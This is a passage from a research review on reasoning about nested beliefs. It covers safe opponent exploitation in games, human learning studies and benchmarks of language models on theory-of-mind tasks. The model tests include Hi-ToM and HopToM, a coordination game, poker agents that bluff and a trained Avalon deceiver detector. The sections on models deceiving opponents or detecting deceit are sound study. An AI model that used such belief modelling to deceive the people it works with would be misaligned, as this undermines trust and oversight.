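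The agent then looks for a strategy that does well against an opponent who follows the observed pattern part of the time and plays freely the rest. Before using this strategy, it calculates how much the best possible opponent would win against it. If that opponent would win over 0.15 chips a hand more than it would against equilibrium play, the agent tries a more cautious strategy.

The table gives results against 24 scripted opponents, in chips per hand compared with equilibrium play. The gains are averages over the last fifth of 800 hands.

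| Strategy | Average gain | Most it could lose to a perfect opponent |
|---|---|---|
| Equilibrium | 0 | 0 |
| Half equilibrium, half best response to the model | 0.227 | 2.04 |
| Li and Huang's agent | 0.209 | 0.15 |
| Best response with perfect knowledge of the opponent | 1.169 | 6.11 |

Li and Huang's agent gains almost as much as the half-and-half strategy, with less than a tenth of the risk. A best response to a model pursues every advantage the model predicts, however slight, so it can become highly exploitable for almost no gain. The agent gives up the small advantages that are risky. Ann can't do this in matching pennies, where halving her risk also halves her profit.

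The limit also protects the agent from opponents that pretend to be weak. One of Li and Huang's opponents played badly on purpose until the agent started exploiting it, then switched to the best response. Against this opponent, a version of the agent with no limit lost an average of 1.25 chips a hand, while the limited one lost 0.009. The limited agent did not have to work out whether the opponent's weakness was genuine or what the opponent expected it to do.

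The agent missed most of the money it could have won, mainly because it lacked evidence. Half of the opponents made small errors throughout the game instead of one or two glaring ones. The agent had begun to exploit only 1 of these 12 after 800 hands, 5 after 2,400, and 7 after 5,000. Another limitation is that the worst case can be calculated exactly only in small games.

### What the guarantee depends on

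Guaranteed-value play doesn't need higher-order estimates, but it still needs first-order ones. The mover's guaranteed value of 2.4 depends on a 20 per cent chance of a hazard. If the hazard were there half the time, the 60 per cent rule could average as little as −3, while a mover that always turned back at an open short route would average at least 0. The mover also needs accurate payoffs. If it valued the safe short route at 20 when the true value was 10, it would enter only 30 per cent of the time, and its guaranteed value would fall to 1.2.

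The guarantee also covers only the moves the player knows about. In the earlier example, Bob had never heard of scissors, so he thought paper guaranteed him at least a draw, but he lost.

In large games, nobody can calculate exactly which strategy has the best guaranteed payoff. Programs for no-limit Texas hold'em solve a simplified version of the game to get an approximation. *Safe Opponent Exploitation For Epsilon Equilibrium Strategies* (Jeary and Turrini, 2023) therefore measures safety against the worst payoff the player's own approximate strategy could get, instead of the value of the game. The player still has a guaranteed minimum payoff, but it is lower if the approximate strategy is weaker.

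With more than two players, an equilibrium strategy may guarantee very little. Suppose Carol joins Ann and Bob, and whoever shows a different side from the other two pays 1 to each of them. If all three toss their coins, each averages 0, and nobody can gain by changing strategy alone. But Bob and Carol could secretly agree to pick a side at random each round and both show it. Ann would then be the odd one out in half the rounds and lose an average of 1 a round, even if she kept tossing her coin.

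Shared interests cause a different problem, because the plan with the best guarantee can be a poor one. When Liz and Robert lose each other in the department store, Liz can guarantee a one-in-four chance of meeting him by choosing one of the four floors at random. No other plan guarantees her a better chance, but they will probably meet if she goes to the coffee bar because she thinks he expects her there. Choosing at random would protect her if Robert were trying to avoid her, but he wants to meet her too.

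*Safe Equilibrium* (2022) offers a compromise for games like these. The player assumes that each opponent will respond sensibly with some probability and otherwise do as much damage as possible. If the player has a model of a particular opponent, it can use that model in place of the worst case. But it must still estimate how likely each opponent is to respond sensibly.

### The price of assuming the worst

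Even against a real adversary, preparing for the worst can be wasteful. The Eater that prepared for both piles of bananas was immune to feints but sometimes saved fewer bananas than a less cautious one would have. In the two-route game, a mover following the 60 per cent rule earns 1.6 less than it could against a guard that can't see the hazard, and 2.4 less than it could against one that wrongly thinks the mover is informed.

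Galinkin, Pountourakis and Mancoridis (2024), in *The Price of Pessimism for Automated Defense*, looked for a similar loss in computer security. In their simulation, an attacker tries to spread ransomware through a network of 50 computers and wins if it controls more than 80 per cent of them. The defender sees alerts, some of them false, and can scan computers, make them harder to attack or restore them to their original state. Restoring carries the largest penalty of the three. Both sides are neural networks that learn by playing against each other.

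Galinkin and colleagues trained one defender, which they call optimistic, against an attacker that could see only the computers it controlled and their neighbours, but not how vulnerable any of them were. They trained another, which they call pessimistic, against an attacker that could see everything the defender could. Each defender then played 500 games against each kind of attacker.

Each defender did relatively better against the kind of attacker it had trained with, but the pessimistic defender did worse on average, and the attacker with little information did extremely well against it. Similarly, the patrols discussed earlier that were designed for an all-knowing intruder were less likely to catch an ignorant one. The pessimistic defender spent 42 per cent of its turns restoring computers, compared with 33 per cent for the optimistic defender, which did more to prevent attacks. Both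 defenders coped well with a scripted attacker that neither had met in training.

Some of this loss comes from the training method. The pessimistic defender learned to keep its losses small and stopped looking for ways to remove the attacker, and further training made it worse. It hadn't found the strategy with the best guaranteed value, so the experiment can't show how much such a strategy would give up. It does show that training a defender against an all-knowing attacker may produce neither a good guarantee nor good results against ordinary attackers.

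### Stopping at first-order beliefs

*Conjectural Online Learning with First-order Beliefs in Asymmetric Information Stochastic Games* (Li, Hammar and colleagues, 2024) describes an agent that models its opponent's strategy but not its opponent's beliefs. The agent keeps a first-order estimate of the state of the world and a list of strategies the opponent might be using, with a probability for each. At every step it picks a strategy from the list according to these probabilities, plans a few moves ahead against it, and updates the probabilities after seeing what happens.

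To predict what a strategy on the list would do, the agent has to assume something about the opponent's beliefs, so it assumes they are the same as its own. This ends the chain of beliefs about beliefs immediately, but it can lead the agent to the wrong strategy.

Suppose, for example, that Ann and Bob play the earlier box game many times, with the prize in a new place each time. Ann always sees where it is, and Bob gets a clue that is right 80 per cent of the time. He walks towards the box he favours 90 per cent of the time, so he walks towards the prize in 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 74 per cent of games. Ann assumes that he knows what she knows, so she attributes every wrong turn to carelessness. If her list of possible Bobs includes one who follows his own judgement 90 per cent of the time and one who does so 75 per cent of the time, she will settle on 75 per cent because it is closer to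 the 74 per cent she observes, even though the true figure is 90.

Ann's mistake is harmless as long as nothing changes, because she predicts that Bob will walk towards the prize 75 per cent of the time and he does so 74 per cent of the time. But if someone gives Bob a perfect clue, he will go the right way 90 per cent of the time, and Ann will still expect 75. With a second-order estimate, she would have known that his errors came from his clue. One advantage of modelling beliefs as well as behaviour is that the model can still work when the other agent learns something new.

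Li and colleagues prove that their agent's probabilities end up on the strategies that best fit what it observes, which might not include the true one. They also prove that if play settles down, each player responds as well as possible to its best-fitting guess. This second proof doesn't show that play will settle down, and it covers only a simpler kind of game, in which the players see each other's actions and a new state is drawn at random each round.

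They tested the method on data from a system of 64 servers under ten types of attack. The defender saw only the number of alerts and had to decide when to restore the servers. It considered two possible attackers, one that planned one step ahead and one that planned two. After about five time steps, it correctly settled on the attacker that planned one step ahead. Its costs were much steadier than those of two standard learning methods. However, this was an easy test of its ability to identify an opponent, because there were only two candidates and one of them was right.

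### From rewards to beliefs in people

People can also learn to play a game without estimating anybody's beliefs, by repeating actions that have earned high payoffs. In *Belief over Reward in Human and AI Competition*, Griessinger, Coricelli and Khamassi designed a two-player game in which this habit puts one player at a disadvantage. In equilibrium, each player chooses one action two-thirds of the time and the other a third of the time, and both earn the same on average. Player 1 can get the highest payoff, 100 points, from the action they should choose more often, but Player 2 can get it only from the action they should choose less often.

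Sixty-four people played two blocks of 100 rounds, each block against a different person. Those playing as Player 2 chose the tempting action 48 per cent of the time in the first block and 45 per cent in the second, compared with one third at equilibrium. Only 15 per cent of them won more points than their opponents.

Griessinger and colleagues compared participants' choices with three models of learning. The first repeats actions that have been well rewarded. The second predicts the opponent's next move from its past moves, which takes only a first-order estimate. The third also accounts for how the player's own past moves change what the opponent expects, and therefore does next, which takes a second-order estimate. The third model fitted most participants best. Nearly a third were closer to one of the two simpler models, but fewer than 10 per cent were closest to the reward-based one.

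People in Player 2's position whose play looked more like the third model came closer to equilibrium and fell less far behind their opponents. They didn't earn significantly more points, but their opponents earned fewer. The game therefore can't be zero-sum, since one player's loss would then be the other's gain. This means that playing the equilibrium strategy needn't guarantee a player anything.

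In another experiment, 76 people played against two computer opponents, one using the second model and the other using the third. People playing as Player 1 earned more against the computer with the simpler model, while the choice of opponent made no difference for those playing as Player 2.

Griessinger and colleagues argue that good play requires people to move from reward-based to belief-based learning. Their results fit this idea, but they compared different people rather than following anyone through such a change. People who reason more about their opponents might also differ in other ways that help them resist a tempting payoff. People in Player 1's position who played with more sophistication in the first block against human opponents also did better on separate tests of reasoning, but this wasn't true of people in Player 2's position.

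## How well do current AI systems reason about beliefs about beliefs?

A language model may answer questions about nested beliefs in a story, use such beliefs to choose its own move, or use them to deceive somebody or catch a deceiver. Success at one of these tasks is weak evidence of success at the others. A model reading a test story is given the facts about who saw what and only has to answer a question, while a model playing a game also has to detect that another player's beliefs matter and take them into account when it acts.

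Kosinski reported in 2024 that language models of the time solved classic false-belief tests about as well as six-year-old children. But Ullman had found in 2023 that trivial changes to the test stories made models fail, which suggested that they were relying on familiar patterns. Other researchers responded with harder tests, some of which add more layers of belief.

### Nested beliefs in a story

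Hi-ToM, a test from 2023, uses short stories in which people move objects between containers. In a made-up story of the same kind, Ann, Bob and Carol are in a kitchen, and there is a melon in the basket. Carol leaves. Bob moves the melon to the crate while Ann watches, and then he leaves. Ann moves the melon to the drawer.

| Question | Answer |
|---|---|
| Where is the melon? | Drawer |
| Where does Ann think it is? | Drawer |
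| Where does Ann think Bob thinks it is? | Crate |
| Where does Ann think Bob thinks Carol thinks it is? | Basket |

Hi-ToM's questions contain up to four names and come with 15 possible answers. In some stories the characters also make public or private claims, which may be false, about where the object is. Hi-ToM calls a question with four names fourth-order, but this report would call the estimate needed to answer it fifth-order, because the reader is estimating the first person's estimate. Counting the names is the simplest way to avoid confusing the two labels.

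In *Mind the Perspective*, Lei, Hu and colleagues (2026) have a language model work through such a question one person at a time. The model first turns each sentence into simple facts, and a program tracks which facts are true after each event. To produce Ann's version of the story, the model removes whatever she couldn't observe and keeps her previous belief where she has seen nothing new. It then makes Bob's version from Ann's, and Carol's from Bob's. Finally, it only has to say where the melon is in Carol's version. In the example, Ann's version contains everything, Bob's ends with the melon in the crate, and Carol's ends with it in the basket.

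Each version must come from the one before. Suppose Carol secretly watched through the window as Bob moved the melon. She knows the melon is in the crate, but Bob doesn't know she saw him move it, so the answer to the last question is still "basket". A method that started from everything Carol saw would wrongly answer "crate".

In June 2026 Lei and colleagues reported results on 400 Hi-ToM questions. With their method, GPT-5.4 and Qwen3.5-27B answered all of them correctly, and Gemini 3 Flash and Gemma 4 missed only a few. Without the method, GPT-5.4 reasoned step by step and answered 78 per cent correctly. The method used about eleven times as much text per question.

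The model and the procedure together produced the perfect score. The prompts include rules about who can observe what, for instance that everybody notices when someone enters or leaves a room. Lei and colleagues acknowledge that their method may need more work in open-ended settings, where nobody supplies such rules. It already did slightly worse on FanToM, a test based on conversations that people join and leave, where GPT-5.4 scored 97.5 per cent and Gemma 4 scored 86 per cent. A common mistake was assuming that someone who heard the end of a conversation had heard all of it.

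Without the method, GPT-5.4 got 71 per cent of the four-name questions right but only 60 per cent of the two-name ones. We would expect the opposite if each extra name required another step of reasoning.

### Deep questions with shallow answers

If nobody leaves the kitchen until the melon is in the drawer, every question in the table has the same answer, and a reader can get it from a single event, however many names the question contains. *Beyond Belief Nesting* (You, Wang and colleagues, 2026) checked how often this happens in published tests. For each question, it identified the event that settles what the first person believes, the event that settles what the first person thinks the second believes, and so on, then counted the separate events. By this count, the three-name question depends on one event if everybody stays to the end, but on three in the original kitchen story: Ann's move,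 Bob's move, and the melon being in the basket at the start.

Of Hi-ToM's 120 four-name questions, only 3 depend on four separate events, and 89 depend on one or two. In 102 of the 120 (85 per cent), the right answer is also the object's true location or the answer to a question with fewer names. The same is true of 67 per cent of two-name questions, and this difference may explain why GPT-5.4 did better on the four-name questions.

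You et al. found a similar problem in a test that other researchers had used to argue that language models match adults at higher-order theory of mind. They checked the test's 70 statements about mental states with the help of a language model. No statement above the test's third level depended on a separate event for every layer. Of the 21 true statements with at least three layers, 10 came from stories that spelled out the nested mental state, so a reader only had to find the sentence that stated it.

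Hi-ToM's answer key also has faults. The test contains each of its 600 questions twice, in two prompt formats, and for 138 of them the two copies have different answers marked as correct. A model that always gives both copies the same answer can score at most 88.5 per cent on the full set. When You and colleagues ran Lei and colleagues' method on Hi-ToM, it scored between 61 and 80 per cent, depending on the model. With Gemini 3 Flash it scored 67.5 per cent, compared with 98.5 per cent in Lei and colleagues' own study.

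The faulty key can't explain a gap that large by itself. You and colleagues adapted the prompts and didn't ask the models for extended reasoning, while Lei and colleagues used a selection of the questions. It isn't clear which of these differences mattered most. The score of 100 per cent is therefore good evidence about performance on one selection of questions with one set of prompts, but we can learn little from it about four-layer reasoning, because so few of the questions require it.

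You et al. wrote their own test, HopToM, in which the number of separate events always equals the number of names. The table shows the percentage of correct answers models gave in September 2026 when they had to reply directly, without options to choose from.

| | One name | Two | Three | Four | Five |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | 92 | 62 | 58.5 | 32.5 | 36 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 69.5 | 33 | 42.5 | 16 | 21.5 |
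| Gemini 3 Flash | 72.5 | 34.5 | 41 | 17 | 16 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 60 | 49 | 32.5 | 14.5 | 14 |
| 20 people, three stories | 58.3 | 31.7 | 58.3 | 6.7 | 11.7 |

The last row isn't a fair comparison because the people, unlike the models, couldn't reread the stories. It does show that people also fail at four or five layers. When four-name questions about the same stories had shortcuts, people got 42 per cent right.

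These figures understate what the models can do. With extended reasoning, the four models averaged about 60 per cent on four-name questions and 58 per cent on five-name ones. Scores also depend on the answer format. When the models could choose from seven options on a set of 900 questions, Claude Opus 5.5's score rose from 34 to 92 per cent, while GPT-6 Sol's rose only from 55 to 58. You and colleagues point out that options can give hints and let a model eliminate wrong answers, and they treat the open answers as the better measure. But random guessing would score only 14 per cent, so the open format may also understate Claude's ability.

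A study by You and colleagues examined two smaller models whose inner workings are open to researchers, Gemma 4 31B and Qwen3-32B. When these models got a four-name question wrong, they often gave the answer to a question with fewer names, 75 per cent of the time for Gemma and 50 per cent for Qwen. In the kitchen example, this would be like answering "crate" when the question is about Carol. The researchers then hid one paragraph of the story at a time. For this kind of wrong answer, the paragraph that mattered most was usually the one that settled the shorter question, so the models had found real evidence but for the wrong layer of belief.

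One remedy is to leave part of the reasoning to a program. In a study by You and colleagues, each model recorded who saw each event and who knew that they saw it, and a program worked out the nested beliefs from those records. On four-name questions, this raised the average score from 39 per cent with step-by-step reasoning to 70 per cent. In a check on 90 questions, the program got 73 per cent right using the models' records and 100 per cent using correct ones, so the remaining errors there came from how the models had read the story.

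### Allowing for a partner's ignorance

Rocca, Boukortt and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Sally-Anne*, gave language models a problem similar to that of Liz and Robert, who were lost in a department store and had to go to the same place without communicating. Two copies of a model each play a person with a profession, and they win if they choose the same word from a list of four. In one scenario, a tailor and a surgeon choose from "bicycle", "scalpel", "fabric" and "stitches", and the best choice depends on what each player knows.

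| Who knows the other's profession? | Expected choice | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Both | Stitches | It suits both professions |
| Only the tailor | Scalpel | The surgeon has no reason to think of tailoring |
| Neither | Bicycle | It has nothing to do with either profession |

In the middle case, the tailor needs a second-order estimate that the surgeon doesn't know who she is. The surgeon has to expect her to allow for this, which takes a third-order estimate. Because the prompts explain who knows what, the game tests whether models can act on beliefs more than whether they can work them out.

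Rocca and colleagues tested 14 models in July 2026, with 90 games each. Gemini 3.1 Pro made the expected choice almost every time, whether both players or only one knew the other's profession. Most of the others did so in 20 to 30 per cent of games when only one player knew. Two players choosing at random would both choose the expected word about 6 per cent of the time, so these models did better than chance but were far from reliable. Usually the better-informed player didn't allow for the other's ignorance and chose its own word or the shared one.

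When neither player knew the other's profession, most models almost always failed unless prompted to think about what the other player knew. Even Gemini 3.1 Pro had trouble without that prompt. The players tended to choose the word that suited their own profession, as if the other player would think of it too.

Some models described both players' knowledge correctly and still chose badly. A model that passes a reading test may therefore fail to use the same reasoning when it has to act.

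The results are limited evidence about the best models in general, because Gemini 3.1 Pro was the only large frontier model in the study. Most of the others had only 1 to 31 billion parameters. Gemini 3.1 Pro also wrote the scenarios, which may have made the intended associations easier for it to recognize. The study did not include a human comparison.

The expected answer is also debatable when neither player knows the other's profession. A tailor who sees "scalpel" and "stitches" on the list might guess that her partner is a surgeon. If the surgeon makes a similar guess, they could both reasonably choose "stitches" and win. Rocca and colleagues would count this as an accidental match.

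### Playing against an opponent that adapts

In *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models*, Sohail, Zhong and colleagues (2026) had people and language models play the same two games against computer programs. They collected the models' data between August and October 2025, so the study covers GPT-5 but no newer models.

In the first game, an employee decides whether to work or shirk, and an employer decides whether to inspect. The person or model plays the employee for 150 rounds. The program playing the employer accounts for how its moves change what the employee expects, so an employee who settles into a habit will do badly.

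Some models played normally, while others first had to predict the employer's move and then choose accordingly.

| Player | Points per round, normal prompt | Points per round, predicting first | How good were the predictions? |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | about 27 | – | – |
| GPT-5 | 26.6 | – | – |
| GPT-4.1 | 18.5 | 27.8 | Better than chance |
| DeepSeek | 18.0 | 25.1 | No better than chance |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 14.2 | 22.4 | Worse than chance |

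Without a special prompt, GPT-5 did about as well as people, and so did GPT-4.1 when it made a prediction before choosing. Sohail and colleagues compared the players' choices with the same three kinds of learner that Griessinger and colleagues used. The learner with second-order estimates best matched the choices of both people and GPT-5, though it changed its choice less often than GPT-5 did.

However, a higher score doesn't always mean better reasoning about the opponent. DeepSeek and Gemini earned much more when they predicted first, even though their predictions were at or below chance. DeepSeek had previously shirked in nearly every round, and the new prompt made it vary its choices. Across the groups, players who switched more often earned more. Varying choices can help against an employer that exploits habits, even when the player predicts badly.

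The second game was rock-paper-scissors against programs that reasoned at three different depths. GPT-5 scored higher than people at every depth. People did slightly worse as the programs reasoned more deeply, while GPT-5 did better. An analysis of the choices suggested that GPT-5 usually reasoned one level above whichever program it faced. People clearly did this only against the simplest program.

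This is the best evidence among these studies that a language model can adjust its depth of reasoning to its opponent. But GPT-5 had a written record of past choices in its prompt, while people had three seconds to make each choice. In de Weerd and colleagues' simulations of the same game, agents seemed to gain more from remembering past moves than from modelling beliefs. Sohail and colleagues found weak and statistically non-significant correlations between how often players matched their opponent's depth and how high they scored, so it is uncertain how much of GPT-5's success came from judging its opponents' depth correctly.

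### Poker players that take notes

In *Readable Minds*, Lin and Hou (2026) had three copies of Claude Sonnet 4, a model from May 2025, play Texas hold'em against one another. They ran 20 sessions of up to 100 hands, varying whether the agents could keep notes between hands and whether they received advice on poker strategy, with five sessions for each combination.

Lin and Hou had Claude Sonnet 4 score the agents' notes from 0 to 5 for how well they modelled an opponent. A level 1 note records how often the opponent folds, and a level 2 note describes him as aggressive. Level 3 is a prediction of what he will do in a given situation, and level 4 is a plan based on such a prediction. Only level 5 needs a second-order estimate, in which the agent considers what the opponent thinks of the agent. GPT-4o rescored a sample of 127 notes. Its scores matched Claude's exactly on about 80 per cent of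 them and never differed by more than one level.

The highest level averaged 3.0 in sessions with memory and strategy advice, and 2.8 in sessions with memory but no advice. It was 0 in all ten sessions without memory. Lin and Hou conclude that memory is both necessary and sufficient for behaviour that resembles theory of mind.

The experiment doesn't support so strong a claim. The scores came from the agents' notes, and the agents without memory weren't allowed to write any, so one of them could have thought carefully about its opponents during a hand and still scored 0. The two groups' instructions also differed, as Lin and Hou acknowledge, since one group was allowed to write files and the other was told not to. Agents without strategy advice were also told to track their opponents, so their interest in opponents wasn't entirely spontaneous.

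It is also unclear how often the agents reasoned about beliefs about beliefs. Lin and Hou write that individual agents often reached level 5, and they give examples such as an agent noting that an opponent had adapted to the agent's raises. If this refers to the same scores, it contradicts the maximum of exactly 3 that they report for all five sessions with memory and strategy advice.

Of 56 descriptions of opponents in the notes, 55 per cent matched how the opponent differed from the rest of the table, which is hardly better than chance. Stronger descriptions did tend to be of opponents who played more unusually. Agents with memory changed their play about twice as much after first describing an opponent as agents without memory did at arbitrary points, but a before-and-after test of this change was not significant. The winnings could not show that memory helped, because everyone at a table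 played under the same conditions and one agent's gain was another's loss.

Lin and Hou also found that agents in all conditions bluffed with weak hands, in 14 to 25 per cent of hands. Bluffs based on a prediction that a particular opponent would fold occurred in 18 per cent of hands with memory and strategy advice, in 12 per cent with memory alone, and never without memory. But this kind of bluff requires a model of the opponent by definition, and agents without memory had no notes to record one in.

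Even a bluff of this kind may not require an agent to estimate what its opponent believes. In one example, an agent noted that an opponent, Doyle, folded when others bet aggressively. It then raised three times with a weak hand until Doyle folded. The agent could have planned this from Doyle's habits alone, without considering what cards he thought it had.

### Finding the liars in Avalon

*AVCORP* tests detection in a simplified version of Avalon, a game of hidden roles. Three of the five players are good and two are evil. The evil players know who is who, while each good player knows only their own role. In each round, a leader chooses two or three players for a quest, and each chosen player secretly plays a card marked "pass" or "fail". A single fail card makes the quest fail. The players then discuss what happened, and one good player, the Investigator, tries to identify the two evil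 ones.

The Investigator writes down how suspicious each player looks and what would explain their behaviour if they were good and if they were evil. For players under strong suspicion, the Investigator also asks what they want it to believe, and why. *AVCORP* calls this second-order. In this report's terms, it is closer to a third-order estimate, because a deceiver who wants to change the Investigator's mind has to consider what the Investigator believes.

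In one game, a two-player quest fails and a good player accuses one of the evil players, who deflects. The Investigator infers that the accused player hopes the uncertainty will delay a decision. It treats the deflection as evidence of what the player wants, much as the used-car buyer can ask what the seller gains from his answer.

The training material consists of 250 games with 5,000 utterances, most of them written by language models. Other models checked the dialogue and the Investigator's reasoning, and two people reviewed the choice between alternative versions of that reasoning. The Investigator had named both evil players by the end of 93 per cent of these games, compared with the one in six expected from random guessing.

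The researchers trained Qwen3-8B, a fairly small model, on this material. On 25 unseen games, the best trained version identified evil players better than GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, and about as well as Claude Opus 5.5. On 20 games played by people, every trained version did better than the untrained model in all rounds. The measure was the F1 score, which rises when a model finds evil players and falls when it accuses good ones.

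The games with people are the more convincing test. In the artificial games, a program decided the teams, votes and quest results before the models wrote the conversation, so a lie couldn't change the result, and the evil players weren't choosing their words to win. The new games also came from the same process as the training games, which gave the trained model an advantage over the frontier models.

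An Investigator can sometimes find an evil player without thinking about anyone's beliefs. If it goes on a quest with one other player and the quest fails, that player must be evil. If two other players go on a quest that fails, at least one of them is evil, which rules out one of the six possible evil pairs. A detector that learned to use the quest record would improve even if it learned nothing about deception.

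Better detection after this training therefore doesn't show that better reasoning about beliefs caused the improvement. Ding and colleagues could link children's lying to what they had learned about beliefs because a control group had lessons about something else. Comparing the trained model with an untrained one doesn't isolate the cause in the same way, because the trained model has also learned the rules of Avalon, how games usually go and the answer format used in the test.
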